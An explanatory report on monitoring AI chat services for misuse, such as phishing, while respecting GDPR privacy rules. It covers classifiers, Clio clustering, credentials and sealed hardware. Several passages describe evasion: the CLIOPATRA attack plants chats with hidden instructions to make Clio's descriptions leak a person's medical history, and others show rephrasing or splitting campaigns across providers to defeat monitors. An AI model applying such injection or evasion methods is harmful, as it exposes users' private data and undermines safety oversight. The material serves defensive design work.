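In staged monitoring, a classifier scores each message for signs of misuse in the server's memory while the model answers it. If the score is low, the safety system discards the message and the score within seconds. If the score is high, the system copies the suspicious passage to a separate store. A trained reviewer can open it there, and the system records who opened it, when and for which case. The user's chat history still exists, but the safety team cannot search it.

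This design eases the necessity and storage limitation problems. With the more accurate classifier from the earlier example, a service that handles 10 million chats a day would store only about 190 of them for review.

Some measures need no human reader. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back an answer to a suspicious request while it runs more checks, and the user sees nothing if the checks fail. If a business customer's traffic repeatedly looks dangerous, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. It usually allows seven days before it ends the customer's access to the model.

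Staged monitoring misses misuse that looks innocent in a single chat. A polite email asking a customer to confirm her details might get a low risk score each of the 300 times the model writes a version of it. To find such emails, the provider can store a short numerical summary, called a sketch, of each email the model writes instead of the text. One method, MinHash, splits the text into overlapping runs of five words, hashes every run with 64 functions and keeps the smallest result from each. The share of the 64 results that match between two sketches estimates how much wording the emails have in common.

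Suppose two phishing emails of 120 words differ only in the bank's one-word name, which appears three times. Each email has 116 five-word runs, and the name affects at most 15 of them. The emails therefore share at least 101 of 131 different runs, or 77%, while unrelated emails share almost none. Software can use this overlap to group the emails without storing any text. The sketches are still personal data, because each is linked to an account. A gang can also defeat them by asking the model to rephrase every email.

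### Grouping chats by meaning

Rephrasing is less of an obstacle for a tool that compares what chats are about. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe such a tool at Anthropic, which now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A small model summarises each chat in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Another model converts the summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
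3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, and moves the centres until the groups settle.
4. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a description.
5. Software drops groups with too few accounts or chats, and a model removes any description that contains private information.

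Processing 100,000 chats cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a service with 10 million chats a day would have paid roughly $4,900 a day.

Tamkin and colleagues tested how well Clio groups chats by topic, using 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the correct category. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, partly because the categories overlapped and the model tended to avoid writing about these topics. In a sample of 5,000 real chats, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. An automated auditor found none in the final descriptions.

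These privacy results don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio to find abusers. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. The GDPR then applies in full. Anthropic has a good reason to switch off the minimum sizes, because they would hide any abuse ring with too few accounts. But a provider that tells users only about the anonymous version would mislead them.

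Safety runs have found misuse that other tools would miss. Clio identified a large group of accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam, although no single chat broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them, and Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone for being in such a group. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Fixing such errors means staff read fewer innocent chats.

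A provider can also give its safety team only the anonymous descriptions. Anthropic did this with the results of a 2026 pilot for outside researchers, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The team could use a group titled "write bank alerts that ask for passwords" to improve its phishing classifier, but not to find out whom to investigate.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from July, give three criteria for such descriptions. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to data held elsewhere or infer something specific about that person. Descriptions that meet all three are safely anonymous. The provider still needs a legal basis for producing them, because it makes them from personal data.

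Researchers disagree about whether Clio's descriptions are safe. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of the system. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and plants chats that resemble that person's medical chat and contain hidden instructions to reveal details in the description. The attacker plants one fewer chat than the minimum group size, so the group appears only if the target's chat joins it. The attack extracted the person's medical history in up to 65% of synthetic cases, with almost no wrong answers.

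Anthropic considers the attack impractical because outsiders learn the sampling period only after a study ends. It also reports, in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), that privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who knows the study's design, and that abusers already send Claude huge numbers of chats.

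Sampling gives considerable protection. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million chats, the target's chat has a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and an attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample must send about 20,000. But a safety team that analyses all traffic doesn't have this protection, so it should treat its group descriptions as personal data and restrict who can read them.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. A method M satisfies it if, for any two sets of chats x and x′ that differ in one chat and any set of results E,

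Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, no result can depend much on whether any one chat was in the data. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Clio with this guarantee. It adds random noise to the grouping and the counts, and a model writes each group's description from a list of common keywords without seeing the chats. At the weakest privacy setting, the method covered 72% of the topics that an ordinary version found. At the strictest, it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

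The weakest setting protected users very little. Its ε values add up to 17, so adding one chat can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 24 million. The strictest setting's values add up to 5, which allows a factor of up to about 148. The guarantee covers only a single chat, not everything a user has written. Stronger privacy hides small groups by design, so the method suits public statistics much better than a search for 40 accounts among millions.

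### Codes that only the business customer can match

A bank that runs an assistant on a provider's model can send the provider a code for each customer. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* asks businesses to make this code by hashing the user's name or email address. OpenAI can then block one user and notify the bank, and only the bank can match the code to a customer. Without codes, one abuser can affect the bank's other customers. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, warns its own customers in *User tracking* that if a request has no user code, the provider sees their whole account as one user.

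Codes reduce the personal data that the provider holds and leave the investigation to the company that knows the user. The provider probably still falls under the GDPR, for two reasons in the EDPB's draft on anonymisation. When the provider answers the bank's customers on the bank's behalf, it must treat the data as the bank would, and the bank can name everyone. When the provider scans for its own purposes, the draft treats a person as identifiable if the provider can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, as it does when it blocks a code. The Court of Justice left this question open in *EDPS v SRB* and could still disagree with the regulators.

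The bank should use a keyed hash and keep the key to itself. If every business hashed email addresses without a key, a person would have the same code at a bank, a clinic and a dating site, and the provider could follow her from one to the next. A separate key for each business prevents this, but it also prevents the provider from noticing that a phisher blocked by one business has moved to another.

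The system depends on honest business customers. OpenAI recommends the codes but does not require them, and a gang that registers as a business can invent a new one for every request. OpenAI responds to repeated violations by closing the whole account. Mistakes are also hard to correct because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock a code. The bank could give a wrongly blocked customer a new code, but it could also give one to a guilty customer. OpenAI currently restricts or blocks codes over suspicious biology or chemistry requests, so the design has not yet been shown to work against phishing.

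### Dividing the key to a log

Under split custody, no single organisation can find out who made an output. In the case of the fake identity badge, the provider could store a fingerprint of every image next to an encrypted account number. Decrypting the number would require two key shares, one held by the provider and one by an independent trustee, such as an auditor or a law firm.

A provider can easily divide a key between itself and a trustee. It generates a random string as long as the key and gives that string to the trustee. The provider then keeps a second string that marks where the key and the random string differ, and deletes the key. Each string alone looks random, but together they restore the key. Threshold decryption is a better version in which each party does part of the decryption, so nobody ever holds the complete key. The trustee takes part only if the provider shows a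 specific complaint about a specific file, or if a court orders it.

Split custody, in which the provider needs a trustee's help to identify a user, prevents staff from looking up users out of curiosity and makes it harder to reuse the log for advertising. It counts in the provider's favour in the balancing test because the GDPR does not generally require it. The log is still personal data for the provider because the provider can lawfully obtain the trustee's help, just as the website operator in *Breyer* could reach the internet provider's records. Split custody also slows tracing. Waiting two days for the trustee is too long when somebody's life is in danger, so the provider would need an emergency procedure and a later check on every use of it.

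There is little evidence from practice. The closest commercial example is OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, in which the customer can hold the encryption keys. Cryptographers have solved a related problem for watermarks. *VOW* (2026) lets someone check a text for a watermark without showing it to the company that holds the secret key:

1. The person checking converts each piece of text into a number h and sends the company h^r, where r is a random secret.
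2. The company raises this to the power of its own secret key s and returns h^(rs), with a proof that it used the correct key.
3. The person removes r and obtains h^s, which shows whether that piece of text fits the watermark.

All calculations use a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out an exponent from the result. The company learns almost nothing except how many pieces it processed. This protects a reporter with a leaked document better than the Transparency Code's rule that companies must delete files they have checked.

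Two organisations could also split the key so that neither could read a mark alone. If s = s₁ + s₂, one computes h^(s₁), the other computes h^(s₂), and multiplying the results gives h^s. A provider that insisted on user-level watermarks could use this method to limit the danger to dissidents, although a government with power over both organisations could still compel them to cooperate.

### Tokens that limit abuse without naming anyone

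Anonymous credentials let a provider check that someone is entitled to use a service without learning who they are. Privacy Pass, an internet standard published in 2024, does this with tokens. One version uses a blind signature, calculated with remainders after division by a large number N. The user's software picks a random token, represented by a number m, and a second random number r. It sends the provider m × r^e, where e is part of the provider's public key. The provider raises this to the power of its private exponent d and returns the result, m^d × r. The software divides by r, leaving m^d, a valid signature on a token the provider has never seen.

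When a customer later spends the token, the provider can verify the signature but cannot tell which customer received it. The provider keeps a list of spent tokens to prevent reuse. If each verified customer gets 100 tokens a day, nobody can send a million requests in a day from one account.

The same property makes the phishing gang much harder to investigate. Its requests arrive without account numbers or payment codes, so the provider cannot tell whether 300 emails come from one person or 300. The provider can refuse a harmful request, but the sender can use another token to try again. Similar wording may reveal a campaign, but the provider has no account to close.

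*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes a partial solution, in which a trusted issuer, such as a government, would give each person only one credential. The user's device would combine a secret in the credential with the name of a service to produce a pseudonym for that service. Someone who opened 40 accounts with one provider would present the same pseudonym each time, so the provider could enforce a ban without learning their name. Pseudonyms at different services would not match, so AI companies could not use them to warn each other about a particular user.

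The proposal assumes that people keep their credentials to themselves. But a scam compound can use the credentials of workers it holds against their will, and poor people may rent theirs out. People without documents may not get a credential, so the provider should offer another way to get access, though gangs will try to use that too.

Some designs require a deposit instead of an identity. In Crapis and Buterin's *ZK API Usage Credits*, a user pays a deposit and receives a secret key k. Each request uses a numbered ticket, and the user's software proves that the deposit covers the cost without showing whose deposit it is. The software also publishes a point (x, y) on the line y = k + ax, where x is computed from the message and a is computed from the key and the ticket number.

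The provider learns nothing useful about k from one point. But if someone uses the same ticket for two different messages, the provider has two points on one line, say (2, 13) and (5, 22). The slope is (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, so k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The cheater has revealed the secret key and loses the deposit.

Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a user breaks its rules. The provider cannot keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. A gang may still treat the loss as a business expense. If the provider destroys a deposit by mistake, the user may have to choose between accepting the loss and showing which prompts were hers.

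Anonymous payment does not make the conversation anonymous. An engineer who replied to the proposal noted that the length of an answer and the server's response time can help link requests to one user. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "anonymity"*, quotes researchers who found in 2026 that language models can infer where people live and what they do from a handful of comments, and then search for them online. A provider that sells anonymous access should therefore not assume that the GDPR no longer applies.

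Other systems try to hide individual requests among many others. *SharedRequest* (2026) mixes real prompts with invented ones and shuffles them before the provider sees them. This would weaken misuse detection further, since a flagged prompt might be an invented one.

### Scanning inside sealed hardware

Confidential computing runs software in a part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read. Recent Intel and AMD server processors and some Nvidia graphics chips support it. The chip encrypts the memory it uses, hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built in at the factory. The user's app compares the signed hash with a published one and sends the conversation only if they match. Apple has used a related approach for AI requests from its devices since 2024.

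A provider could put its phishing classifier inside the sealed area with the model, so that only a short signal would leave it, such as "account 5172, imitation of a bank, high confidence". This is a strong safeguard because it protects users against curious employees as well as hackers. However, the provider would still be the controller. The EDPB's anonymisation draft cites a case about Facebook pages in which the Court of Justice held that an organisation can be a controller without having access to the data.

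The provider gives up human review, so nobody can check whether the classifier was right, and a ban based only on its signal could be an automated decision under Article 22. The provider could let users release the flagged passage when they appeal. This helps innocent users, but the provider learns nothing about guilty users who never appeal. Alternatively, the sealed software could encrypt flagged passages so that a reviewer and a trustee can open them together.

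Outsiders must also trust the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between the processor and its memory and extract secret keys. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the design is supposed to protect users from the operator, who has that access.

### What to write down before the first scan

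A provider that plans to scan every chat almost certainly needs a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the provider to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. For the phishing scan, the risks would include wrongful bans, leaks of flagged chats and users who stop asking about their health. The provider must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and ask for users' views where appropriate.

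If a high risk remains after these measures, Article 36 requires the provider to consult the regulator before it begins processing the data. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply and can extend this by six more. A provider that cannot solve the Article 9 problem with sensitive data has a good reason to consult the regulator, although the regulator might object to its plan.

The written balancing test can be part of the same document, but it should contain evidence, including the alternatives the provider tested, the classifier's error rates and the reason for each deletion date. The privacy notice should state that software checks every chat, that staff may read flagged passages and that the provider compares accounts to find fraud. It should also explain what happens after a flag and how to appeal.

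The provider also has to keep safety data away from training and advertising. A policy is weak protection if the same engineers can query everything. Separate storage, separate encryption keys and a technical block on joining the data sets are better. The provider may use confirmed phishing chats to improve its phishing classifier if it lists this purpose in its notice. Training the general chatbot on them is a different purpose and needs its own justification. The advertising team should never learn that an account triggered a fraud flag.

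### The phishing case from sign-up to deletion

The design below combines several of these techniques for a chatbot that the provider sells directly to the public. In the example, the gang writes its first email on 1 March. The deletion dates are illustrative, and a real provider would have to justify its dates with evidence from its own past cases.

| Stage | What data exist | Who can see them | Legal basis | Deletion |
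|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Email address, payment code, IP address | Billing staff; safety software sees only codes | Contract for billing; legitimate interests for fraud checks | IP logs after 30 days; invoices when tax law allows |
| 1 March: scoring | Prompt, answer and score in memory | Nobody | Legitimate interests | Within seconds if the score is low |
| 1 March: sketch | 64 numbers for each email, with an account code | Nobody; software compares them | Legitimate interests | 31 March |
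| 12 March: flag | 300 emails and 40 account codes | Two reviewers, without names | Legitimate interests | 26 March if nobody has reviewed them |
| 13 March: linking | Three payment codes and recent connection records | The same reviewers | Legitimate interests | With the case file, or at once for cleared accounts |
| 14 March: closure | Case file with the emails, the links and the reasons | Reviewers and a separate appeals reviewer | Legitimate interests | 14 September, unless a dispute is under way |
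| 14 March: block list | Keyed hashes of email addresses and payment codes | Nobody; software checks new sign-ups | Legitimate interests | 14 March of the next year |
| 20 March: badge picture | The victim's copy, a matching fingerprint and an encrypted account code | One reviewer, after the trustee agrees | Legitimate interests of the provider and the victim | Picture with the case file; log entry 30 days after the image was made |

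The classifier scores most of the emails too low to flag them individually. On 12 March the software finds that more than ten accounts have produced nearly identical emails about bank passwords, which triggers the flag under a separate rule. The software copies only those emails to the review store. The gang's other conversations stay in the ordinary chat history, where the reviewers cannot open them. Users can still reread and delete their own chats under the ordinary rules.

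The reviewer first considers whether a reseller runs the accounts. Suppose 37 accounts contain only phishing emails, while three are used differently and the holder of one of those three disputes the flag. She closes the 37 and asks the holders of the other three for an explanation. If they are a reseller's ordinary customers, the provider immediately deletes the flags and copies for their accounts. If the payment cards were stolen, the provider keeps the cards off the block list, because their real owners may want to subscribe later.

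Each of the 37 users receives an explanation that mentions the emails and the shared payment card. The case file records what each account did without calling anyone a criminal, which reduces the risk under Article 10. A person made the decision, so Article 22 is unlikely to apply. The design does not use device fingerprinting, which would need consent under the ePrivacy Directive.

The badge picture arrives six days after the closures. The provider computes its fingerprint and finds a match in the image log, but the account number in that entry is encrypted. The reviewer sends the trustee the complaint and the reference for that one entry. The trustee releases its share, and the decrypted number belongs to one of the 37 closed accounts. If it had belonged to any other account, the provider would have had a reason to suspect that account but not yet a reason to ban it.

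The provider tells the impersonated bank about the emails and sends other AI companies the wording of the template, without account details. It gives the police the users' records only under a valid order, and keeps the records that the order covers past their normal deletion date.

Every three months the provider counts how many flags its reviewers cleared and how many bans it reversed on appeal. If most flags prove wrong, it raises the threshold and updates the impact assessment. The Article 9 problem remains, because no court has decided whether discarding sensitive messages within seconds is enough.

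### Misuse that gets through

A careful fraudster can avoid detection at every stage. He opens one account with his own card, asks for a polite reminder to update account details, and sends the result to 10,000 people outside the provider's platform. The request looks like ordinary office work, and there is no second account to compare it with. The provider may find the text later if a victim complains within 30 days, but he can change enough words to prevent a match.

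A group can split a phishing campaign between AI providers, using one model to write the email, another to translate it and a third to build the web page that collects the passwords. Each provider sees only a fragment that looks harmless. To combine the fragments, the companies would have to share their customers' conversations, which would be very hard to justify. Slow campaigns are also hard to trace, because providers delete the first drafts before the last emails arrive.

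Rare but extreme misuse is also hard to find. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case, because it looks for patterns across many chats. A classifier might recognise an explicit request for help with a biological weapon but miss a series of ordinary laboratory questions from someone who never mentions the purpose.

People can also avoid AI providers altogether by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. A gang that does this leaves no account, payment record or log with a provider, so investigators have to work from the emails, the web domain and the bank transfers.
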